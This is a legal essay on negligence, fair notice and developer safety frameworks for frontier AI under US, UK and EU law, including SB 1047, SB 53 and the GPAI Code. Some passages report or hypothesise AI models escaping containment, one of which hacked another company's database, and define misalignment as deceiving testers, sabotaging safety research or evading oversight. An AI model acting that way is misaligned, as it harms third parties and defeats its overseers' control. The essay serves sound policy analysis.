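LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Someone installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on its billing manager's computer, which exposed a file containing the personal information of 9,300 people. The FTC concluded that LabMD's security as a whole was unreasonable. Its order, which was to last at least 20 years, required the company to set up and maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In 2018 another federal appeal court cancelled the order.

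In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that negligent security could be an unfair practice. The decision therefore does not contradict *Wyndham*, which was about whether an open standard can bind a company. Tjoflat objected that the FTC had repeated the standard in its order without saying what LabMD had to do.

He illustrated this with an imaginary hearing. Suppose the FTC asks a judge to hold LabMD in contempt because its programme lacks some measure, x. Equally qualified experts for the two sides disagree about whether a reasonable programme needs x. The order does not mention x, so the judge cannot tell which expert is right, and the FTC cannot prove a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", as contempt requires. If the judge orders LabMD to add x anyway and it turns out not to be enough, the FTC can return to ask for y and then z,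 and the court ends up managing the company.

Experts also disagree in ordinary negligence trials, and juries choose between them. If Tjoflat's example showed that nobody can apply a reasonableness standard, much of negligence law would be unworkable too. The example is more persuasive as an objection to vague orders issued after an investigation. Legislators cannot list every precaution in advance, but a regulator that has investigated a company should be able to say what was missing. Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have obtained an enforceable order by requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs.

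Still, the decision may go too far. The FTC's order did contain some detail, requiring a named person in charge, a risk assessment, regular testing and an outside assessment every two years. An order that dealt only with unauthorised programs would not have fixed LabMD's other weaknesses. The ruling binds federal courts in only three states and, according to the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, "could have been worse for the FTC". But the agency took it seriously, and in 2020 announced that it was writing more specific orders, with requirements such as encryption, access controls and staff training.

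An attorney general enforcing a duty like SB 1047's would be wise to seek specific orders. An injunction to take reasonable care would add almost nothing to the statute. A court could much more easily enforce an order to withhold a named model until outside testers had checked whether it could help someone make a pathogen. British safety inspectors can already issue notices that identify what is wrong and, if the inspectors choose, offer the employer more than one way to fix it. A developer that ignored such an order could hardly claim lack of notice, although the regulator would need enough expertise to write it.

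### Europe

European law also requires notice. Under the EU principle of legal certainty, rules must be clear enough for people to know their obligations. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars a conviction for something that was not a crime when it was done, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as requiring that people be able to foresee what conduct is criminal. The EU has not joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same guarantee.

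Neither principle has required legislators to list every prohibited act. In Cantoni v. France (1996), French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of illegally selling medicines because the shop stocked products such as vitamin C. The legal definition of a medicine left room for doubt, but the Strasbourg court found no violation. It said that people may need legal advice to understand a law, and that professionals are expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in AC-Treuhand v. Commission (2015), upholding fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for a cartel. EU competition law did not mention consultants, but the firm should have expected the rules to cover what it did.

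AI developers with large legal departments would find it hard to distinguish these cases. Their strongest challenge would be to Article 55's unqualified obligation to mitigate systemic risks, since a provider could fairly argue that it had no notice of how much mitigation the law required. But EU law requires obligations to be proportionate, so the Court of Justice would probably read a proportionality limit into the obligation instead of striking it down.

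### Is the objection stronger against criminal penalties?

Courts require more notice for criminal laws than for civil penalties because a conviction can lead to prison and carries more stigma. Civil penalties, in turn, call for more notice than liability that only compensates victims. A company that compensates a victim is paying for a loss, so an objection to unfair punishment hardly applies. California's Civil Code already imposed this kind of liability for harm caused by "want of ordinary care" before anyone proposed SB 1047, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted.

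Whether a penalty is labelled civil or criminal is a crude guide to how much notice is fair. The village in Hoffman Estates could impose fines of no more than $500 a day, but it conceded that its rule was "quasi-criminal", so the rule might need to pass a stricter test. A rule that exposes an AI developer to a $30 million civil penalty might face a more lenient one. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticises the Supreme Court's approach as "a series of blunt categorizations". The European Court of Human Rights looks instead at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, and in 2011 it treated an Italian competition fine of €6 million as criminal. It would probably treat a large fine under the AI Act the same way. Criminal treatment would not be enough for a developer to win, since the supermarket manager in Cantoni lost even though his case was criminal from the start.

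General duties can also work in criminal law. Breaching the main duties in Britain's 1974 Act is a crime, and prosecutors have enforced them for five decades. American courts are more likely to accept an open-ended offence if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. An early draft of SB 1047 required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz feared that company officers could face prosecution for omitting an unlikely disaster from an assessment, but acknowledged that perjury requires wilfulness. An honest mistake about a disaster's likelihood would not have been perjury, but the legislature still dropped the penalty.

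The fair-notice objection is strongest against a law that would imprison an individual who had no guidance and honestly misjudged an unprecedented risk. It is very weak against prosecuting an executive who knowingly defied an order to keep a particular model offline.

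## What does reasonable care require when an industry has no settled practice?

A court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care often starts with what other firms in the industry do. Frontier AI has few settled practices, so a court would have to rely more on weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it could prevent. American and British courts both do this, but the British test is stricter. For the worst AI risks, the choice of test may matter less than how people estimate the probability of a disaster.

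### Two tests for a precaution

The American test comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a tug's crew retied the lines of the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour in New York harbour. The barge broke loose, hit another ship and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave it unattended. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reduced the question to three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). A firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

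B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice P is how much the precaution would lower the probability. Hand concluded, without putting numbers into his formula, that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. In another case two years later, he admitted that courts never have the statistics to estimate the probability.

The British test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a compensation claim over the death of a miner. The Court of Appeal interpreted the words "reasonably practicable", which Parliament later used in the 1974 Act. In the passage that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reproduces, the court required the mine's owner to weigh the "quantum of risk" against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner could omit the precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". A precaution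 can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The trade magazine SHP points out that *Edwards* was not a prosecution and predates the 1974 Act, but HSE applies its test to the Act's duties.

Nobody has settled how far a precaution's cost must exceed its benefit before the disproportion is gross. According to HSE, the courts have given no authoritative guidance. HSE has no formula either and judges each case separately. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Where workers are at risk, a precaution might cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion is gross. For the public, the factor was two for low risks and ten for high ones.

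HSE does not let firms use such calculations to justify doing less than established good practice, or accept a cost-benefit analysis as a firm's whole case. In *Expert guidance on risk management*, HSE says its detailed guidance on these judgements is meant for unusual work with no established good practice, or for work that could end in disaster. Frontier AI fits both descriptions.

### A worked example

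Suppose a developer could install a containment measure that makes it harder for a model to escape from the developer's test computers. The measure costs $30 million a year, and an escape would cause $10 billion in damage. These figures are invented.

If the measure cuts the yearly probability of an escape by 0.5 percentage points, it prevents an expected $50 million of damage a year, and both tests require it. If it cuts the probability by only 0.2 points, the benefit is $20 million, which is less than the measure costs, so the Hand formula does not require it. A British inspector using a factor of three would still require it, because the developer would have to spend up to three times the benefit, or $60 million.

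The table shows what happens if the estimates of 0.5 and 0.2 points are wrong by a factor of ten.

| Cut in yearly probability | Expected benefit per year | Does the Hand formula require it? | Does a factor of 3? | Does a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $200 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 points | $50 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 points | $20 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 points | $5 million | No | No | Yes |
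| 0.02 points | $2 million | No | No | No |

Under the Hand formula, a developer must adopt the measure if it cuts the probability by more than 0.3 percentage points. A factor of three lowers that threshold to 0.1 points, and a factor of ten lowers it to 0.03. A tenfold disagreement between experts can easily matter more than these differences. If the developer's experts estimate a cut of 0.05 points, the developer can omit the measure under either the Hand formula or a factor of three. If the regulator's experts estimate 0.5 points, omitting it fails both tests.

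A developer also has an incentive to prefer the lower estimate. HSE expects firms to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes, particularly if they are using the analysis to argue that they need do nothing more. If the conclusion changes within the range that informed people find plausible, the analysis only weakly supports leaving the measure out.

The developer could also try to narrow the range. Suppose it thinks the measure is equally likely to cut the probability by 0.5 points or by 0.05. The average benefit is $27.5 million, so the Hand formula does not quite require the measure. But if a test could reveal which figure is right, half the time it would lead the developer to install a measure worth $20 million a year more than it costs. The test is therefore worth an average of $10 million a year. If it costs $1 million, the Hand formula requires the test even though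 it does not yet require the measure. When nobody knows the size of a risk, reasonable care often most clearly requires trying to find out.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that AI agents are so useful that even large-scale risks are small by comparison. It adds that developers who claim to foresee these benefits may also claim that they could not have foreseen the harm. The argument about benefits mostly misapplies the test. The developer could sell the same useful model with containment in place, so a court would ask whether containment is worth $30 million, not whether AI is worth more than $10 billion. The argument is stronger when the only effective precaution is to withhold the model, because the burden then includes everything its users would lose.

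### When a whole industry is careless

If most developers already used the containment measure, a court could skip much of this arithmetic. Common practice shows that a precaution is feasible and that a competent firm should know about it, but it does not prove that firms are doing enough.

The leading case is also one of Hand's, the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two coal barges sank in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs towing them had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. The tug owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand held them liable anyway, writing that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

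Some tug crews did carry radios, as Hurwitz and Lu (2026) note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, so Hand did not have to condemn a universal practice. The radios were also cheap and known to work. Some of the AI precautions people most want, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, do not exist yet. A court could not blame a developer for failing to use a precaution that does not exist, but it could still find that the developer should not have released the model without it.

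A developer's sincere belief in its own judgement is not a defence either. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer thought his haystack was safe and ignored his neighbours' repeated warnings that it might catch fire, which it did. No written standard for haystacks existed, but the court judged him by what a prudent person would have done.

Lawsuits can also help create a custom. Doctors were slow to adopt X-rays after their discovery in 1895, and some regarded them as a toy. Courts soon began to accept X-ray photographs as evidence in malpractice cases, and surgeons were advised to take them for their own protection. X-rays then became normal practice. The first judgments against AI developers could similarly lead developers to adopt whichever tests or records the judges find persuasive, whether or not those are the most useful.

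Written standards are not much more decisive than custom. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions on technology and found that compliance with a standard almost never settled a case, and non-compliance was rarely enough on its own. In one lawsuit over a fatal crash, the judge let Tesla cite an engineering standard to argue that drivers had to supervise its system constantly, but in August 2025 the jury ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. Several bodies have published AI standards before engineers have agreed on what works. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use these standards mainly to assess expert witnesses and to learn which precautions were feasible.

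### SB 1047's factors and the state of the art

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

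Comparing protocols uses custom as evidence. None of the factors was conclusive, so a developer that matched its rivals could still have lost, as the tug owners did, and one with a weaker protocol could have won if its model posed less risk. Under the bill, developers also had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they did not have to follow either.

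Comparing a developer with its rivals would have been awkward in practice. With so few frontier developers, two or three of them could have set the norm, and the developer of the most powerful model might have had no comparable rival. Developers could also have removed trade secrets and dangerous details from the protocols they published. The Attorney General could have demanded the full versions, but a developer could not have read its rivals' full protocols, so it might not have known how its own compared until it was in court.

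The fourth factor avoids this difficulty because a court can assess an investigation without comparing it with another. It also fits the worked example, in which the test was due before the containment measure. If I were a developer reading the bill for guidance, I would start with this factor.

The EU AI Act sets a different standard for evaluating models. Article 55 requires providers to use protocols and tools that reflect the "state of the art", which ordinarily means the most advanced methods available rather than the most common ones. A provider that tests as thoroughly as all its competitors could therefore still fall short if researchers have published a better method. However, the evaluation standard does not specify how far providers must reduce the risks they find.

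The state of the art also moves quickly. In product cases, American courts distinguish what engineers knew and expected when they designed a product from what they could have done. A similar distinction would protect a developer from a judgment based on a test invented a year after release. But a developer can keep improving a model's safeguards while it offers the model to the public, so it should not be able to rely indefinitely on what was known at launch. SB 1047 would have addressed this by requiring developers to reassess their safeguards every year.

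### How far developers' practices differ

Some customs may be forming. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how Anthropic first released a powerful model only to selected parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 more widely in June 2026, it diverted queries on some dangerous topics to a less capable model. In February 2026, OpenAI began letting users verify their identity to gain access for high-risk cybersecurity work. A court could reasonably conclude from these examples that a developer can restrict a dangerous capability without withholding the whole model.

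Ramakrishnan contrasts companies that spend heavily on preventing and monitoring deceptive behaviour with others that may not, and cites a May 2026 report in which former OpenAI employees criticised the safety record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Because this criticism comes from a competitor's former staff, it gives a reason to investigate xAI but does not prove that it was negligent. There is also no agreement on whether developers should publish their models' weights. Publishing them lets outsiders study the models and reduces market concentration, but makes access restrictions very hard to maintain.

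Even a leading developer's practice may fall short of reasonable care. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. Another developer would struggle to defend its own containment by showing that it was as good as OpenAI's at the time. It also could not now claim that such an escape was unforeseeable, although one incident is little evidence of how often to expect another.

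### What standard do scholars propose?

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers partly because the standard of care is hard to define. Scholars disagree about whether courts should try to define one for AI now.

Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, suits AI best for the immediate future. Courts could later adopt ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on baseline standards, and a professional malpractice standard where they do not. In the worked example, strict liability has a clear advantage because a developer that expects to pay the full $10 billion has to estimate the probability itself, and no court has to decide whether 0.05 or 0.5 points was right.

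Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the same lessons help many honest users. He argues that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models, so making them bear all the costs would lead them to withhold useful abilities. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise those benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse a particular request that might lead to a lawsuit.

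His objection is persuasive for everyday uses, but weaker for a model that can help design a pathogen, where a developer ought to be cautious. Strict liability has a different weakness for such models, because a developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. It also applies only after the harm, so a regulator that wants to act earlier still has to decide which precautions to require.

Another problem with Choi's malpractice standard is that courts in medical cases largely defer to what the profession accepts, which is the deference that Hand refused to the tug owners. AI engineers lack the licensing bodies and long record of practice that doctors have, and most of those at the frontier work for a few competing companies. Sharma (2025) would build the missing institutions by turning AI engineering into a profession, and argues that changing the standard of care alone is unlikely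 to reform how developers work. In the meantime, *Operational Agency* (2026) offers a more demanding option, which would hold developers to the care of a prudent expert and judge them by their design choices, such as whether their safeguards are robust and whether a human can oversee the system.

*Acting with AI* (2026) goes further towards a checklist. A developer of AI agents would meet its proposed standard by building in specific features, including "constraint verification gates", that keep an agent within a plan it shares with the user. An auditor could check for these features much more easily than for reasonable care in general. But they address failures of cooperation between an agent and its user, and would do little to stop a user who wants help with an attack. A court that treated them as sufficient would turn the general duty into a specific rule, and specific rules usually miss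 hazards that their drafters did not foresee.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give developers that joined its scheme immunity from claims over misuse by users or, in a weaker version, a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. By contrast, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would let a developer blame a user who had defeated its safeguards only if the attack was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and then use their failure as a defence.

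Ramakrishnan also points out that when a developer investigates a risk, it creates evidence that it knew about the risk, which an injured person can later use in court. Liability can therefore discourage the testing that his preferred standard, the Hand formula, would require. He concludes that negligence law is not enough by itself, and that a government body or independent experts should have the power to make sure developers investigate.

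## Can a developer's own published framework replace a general duty?

California and New York each dropped a general duty and instead required large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. This removes much of the fair-notice problem, because a developer can hardly claim not to have known its own promises. But it also lets the developer decide how much safety the law requires of it.

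### How SB 53 works

Under SB 53, a frontier developer has to publish a framework only if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above a set threshold. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little does not need one, however capable its models are. It must still publish a shorter report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

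The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

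The framework must cover capability thresholds, outside assessors, security and internal use, along with the developer's safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The part on internal use must address the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The remaining subjects are industry standards, internal governance, the response to safety incidents and how the developer updates the framework.

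A developer must review its framework at least once a year, but it can rewrite the document at any time without permission. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No one has to accept the justification, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. The deadline may also let a developer change its framework, release a model under the new terms and tell the public a few weeks later. A court could close this gap by holding the developer to the version that was on its website when it released the model.

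When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under the framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Anyone can then compare what the developer promised with what it says it did. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years.

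The Act prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or breaks its own framework. Causing a catastrophe is not itself grounds for a penalty. While the bill was before the legislature, the office of its author, Senator Scott Wiener, stressed that it did "not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

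Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The loss of the audits matters most because outsiders can now check a developer's conduct mainly against the developer's own account of it.

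### New York's version

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' framework provisions as identical, including the annual review and the 30-day rule. But New York's law adds the words "in detail", which may make an evasive framework easier to challenge there.

From 2027, New York will also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the office does not assess the developer's framework before the developer goes ahead, so a company with a poor framework can still file.

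The office's power to add publication requirements may be more useful. It could, for example, require every framework to define its key terms and state exactly what triggers each safeguard. It is less clear that the office could require the safeguards to be effective.

### The incentive to promise less

To enforce a duty of reasonable care, the Attorney General has to prove that a developer's precautions were inadequate, which may require a long dispute between experts. SB 53 only requires the Attorney General to show that the developer did not do something it promised. If a framework says that outside testers will examine every model for 30 days before release, and they had only 12, the developer has broken the law whether or not 12 days was enough.

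Holding developers to their own published frameworks gives them a reason to make weaker promises. Suppose one developer promises outside testing of every model and does it for nine models out of ten. Its rival promises outside testing "where appropriate" and does it for two out of ten. The first developer is much more careful, but it has violated SB 53 and its rival probably has not, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the second wording.

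A developer can weaken its commitments without deleting any of them. It can promise to "consider" a safeguard instead of applying it, leave a capability threshold undefined, or let a senior committee approve exceptions. Each may be sensible, since a company cannot foresee every situation, and a framework with no flexibility would have the same faults as any other set of specific rules. But an outsider often cannot tell reasonable flexibility from an escape clause until the developer uses it.

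Developers do face pressure to keep their frameworks meaningful. Frameworks are public, so customers, employees and journalists can compare them, and a developer that drops a commitment has to publish its reasons. Developers that offer their most capable models in the EU must also mitigate systemic risk under Article 55, whatever their frameworks say. These pressures probably keep the largest companies from publishing empty frameworks, but they do less to stop commitments from gradually becoming vaguer, which few people outside the field would notice.

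The older industries dealt with this by having a regulator judge the document. The inspectorate must accept a British offshore operator's safety case and any material changes to it. British nuclear site licences come even closer to SB 53, because their standard conditions require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for subjects such as maintenance and emergencies. The operator writes the arrangements and has to follow them, as a Californian AI developer does with its framework. But the arrangements must be adequate, and the regulator can require the operator to submit them for approval. Once the regulator has approved them, the operator cannot change them on its own.

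Adding the word "adequate" to SB 53 would remove most of the reward for a weak framework, because a developer that promised too little would be in breach from the day it published. It would also bring back a general duty, since someone would have to decide what is adequate, and a court could need the same expert evidence as under SB 1047. Legislators can avoid arguments about adequacy only by letting developers set their own standard. A published framework would still make adequacy easier to judge, because the developer would have set out its reasoning in advance.

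### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought it might be capable of facilitating significant cyber harm. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

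The allegation relied on a part of the framework that called for safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. Misalignment here meant behavior such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, so OpenAI needed these safeguards before release but did not appear to have them.

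OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It did not think the model had this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

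One of the two disagreements is about what the framework means. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But OpenAI published its clarification with the model, when it already had an interest in the answer. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

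The other disagreement is about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. If it did, OpenAI needed the safeguards even on its own reading. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that a previous, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A judge would have to decide whose evidence was better, which is very close to the problem that a published framework was supposed to avoid.

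OpenAI could use the ambiguity to argue that it followed its framework. If a court disagreed, the company could still use the ambiguity to argue that its public statements about compliance were reasonable and made in good faith, and so were not prohibited.

A court should be reluctant to reward a developer for unclear drafting. General Electric escaped its fine because the government had written the unclear text, whereas under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework and can fix it at any time. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and they could do the same with a framework. That would encourage developers to write clearly, though not to promise more. A developer would probably respond that a framework is not a contract and that a penalty requires a clear violation.

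Under SB 1047, the wording would have mattered less because a court would have asked whether it was reasonable to release this model without these safeguards. The case might have been longer and harder to predict, but it would have been about safety.

In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office sued OpenAI in November, but over models that slipped out of the company's control during testing in the summer, not over GPT-5.3-Codex. In December Attorney General Rob Bonta said the office was monitoring compliance with SB 53. No court has yet resolved the dispute over what the framework means. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers, who in his summary "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" and communicate honestly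 about it.

### Limits set by the state

Some California legislators now want the state to set limits itself. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring the bill, which targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Becker said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

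These developers would have to publish a monthly report on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, could limit how much computing power goes into more capable systems. It could also delay the internal use of models that automate AI research and require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power to reduce risk.

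Accounts of the bill differ on when the limits would start. The San Francisco Focal's first report describes a cap on self-improvement work and a waiting period before a developer can use a new model to train others, both of which the office would adjust every quarter. Its report the next day, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes powers that the office could use only after regulatory findings. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* mentions a cap, as well as powers that depend on findings and a review of less burdensome options. The bill may therefore combine a standing cap with stronger measures that the office must justify.

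A numerical cap avoids the main weakness of SB 53 because every covered developer faces the same kind of limit, so a careful company is not worse off for promising more. A breach would also be fairly easy to prove before anyone is hurt. Because the office could change the numbers every quarter, they need not become as outdated as the detailed rules that governed the North Sea before Piper Alpha.

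However, the cap would depend heavily on how self-improvement is defined. Suppose the cap is 20% of a developer's computing power, and the developer uses 15% to have AI agents design new training methods and another 10% to have them fix bugs in its training software. The developer is within the cap only if fixing bugs doesn't count as self-improvement. An evaluator can more easily find out how many chips a job used than what it was for. A minimum share for risk mitigation has a similar weakness, because a developer could meet it with large experiments that teach it very little.

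The right number for the cap is also hard to know. Researchers may find ways to make faster progress with less computing power, and a developer could then stay under the cap while the danger grew. The cap deals with only one kind of risk, so a developer could comply with it fully and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The Becker bill could complement a general duty but could not replace it.

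Senator Jerry McNerney introduced related bills. One would pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Another would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators, whom an earlier bill established. That bill appears to be SB 813, which McNerney describes as a voluntary framework. It takes effect on 1 January and sets up organisations to assess AI systems, with requirements for their expertise and independence. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that legislators want independent auditors stationed inside the companies. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package also covers safety standards and plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency.

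These are all proposals, and their terms may change. The legislature does not begin work in earnest until 4 January 2027, and Becker has said that the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided. If legislators put evaluators inside the companies, they will go further than the audits they cut from SB 53. Outsiders argued about OpenAI's tests for long-range autonomy after it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An evaluator inside the company could have examined those tests before the release.

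## How much legal weight should codes of practice carry?

A code of practice is more specific than a general duty and, unlike a developer's own framework, is written by someone else. It sets out steps that will usually satisfy the duty, but the developer can comply in another way. Legislators must decide how much it should matter in court whether a developer followed the code. In Britain, a firm that departs from an approved code must show that it met its duty by other means. The EU gives its code for AI developers less weight. California, by contrast, considered protecting developers that had a certificate from a private body, but dropped the idea.

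### Approved codes in Britain

Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets HSE approve codes that give practical guidance on the general duties or on safety regulations. HSE can write a code itself or approve all or part of someone else's. It must first consult any government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate, then get the consent of the Secretary of State (the responsible minister). It must do the same before revising a code or withdrawing its approval.

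Section 17 explains what a code does in court. Failing to follow one is not an offence, but it matters if HSE prosecutes the firm for breaching a duty that the code covers:

1. The prosecution proves that the firm did not observe a relevant provision of the code.
2. The court then takes the matter covered by that provision as proved against the firm.
3. The firm can still avoid conviction if it satisfies the court that it complied in some other way.

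At the third step, the usual rule in English criminal trials is that a defendant has to show its account is more likely than not to be true. Section 17 may not change who bears the burden, because another section of the Act already makes defendants prove that they did all that was reasonably practicable. But section 17 does give the prosecution a specific precaution to point to, which is much easier to argue about than safety in general.

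Section 17 covers only criminal cases and only departures from a code, so it doesn't protect a firm that followed the code. HSE offers some reassurance in a notice at the front of its codes, where it states that following the advice is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters covered. The employer still has to deal with any hazard the code overlooks.

HSE also publishes a lot of ordinary guidance, which has no special status under section 17. It uses both an approved code and guidance for legionella, a bacterium that can grow in water systems and cause fatal pneumonia. Under the code, whoever controls a building should appoint a competent person to manage the risk. Separate technical guidance recommends storing hot water at 60°C or above. If a hotel appoints nobody, section 17 applies. If it stores its water at 52°C, a prosecutor can cite the guidance as evidence of what the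 hotel could have done, but the court does not have to treat a breach as proved.

This division makes sense for AI too. A regulator could use an approved code for the steps it is confident about and cover test methods, which change every few months, in guidance that it can revise without a minister's consent.

### How the EU wrote its code

Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and allows it to invite model providers to take part. The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others commented on successive drafts. Providers also had their own workshops with the experts, which led campaigners to complain of privileged access. The Office published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code)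 on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate a few weeks later.

The GPAI Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright help providers of general-purpose models meet Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is for the smaller group of providers who must comply with Article 55 because their models pose systemic risk.

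The safety chapter contains ten commitments. A provider must write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy and reassess it at least once a year. For each model, it must look for systemic risks, always including four named in the chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk using model evaluations and other evidence. In most cases, both the provider's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model.

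The provider must also define in advance how much risk it will accept, with a margin for error, and may proceed with a model only if the risks fall within those limits. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office when it releases the model. The remaining commitments cover safeguards, protection against theft of the model, responsibility for each risk within the company, record-keeping and serious incidents. A provider has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

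The GPAI Code is much more demanding than SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its approach to risk but not to conclude that the risk is acceptable. The provider still sets its own limits under the Code, but the AI Office sees them and can challenge them as inadequate under Article 55.

### Who signed

Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Microsoft and IBM also signed. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it.

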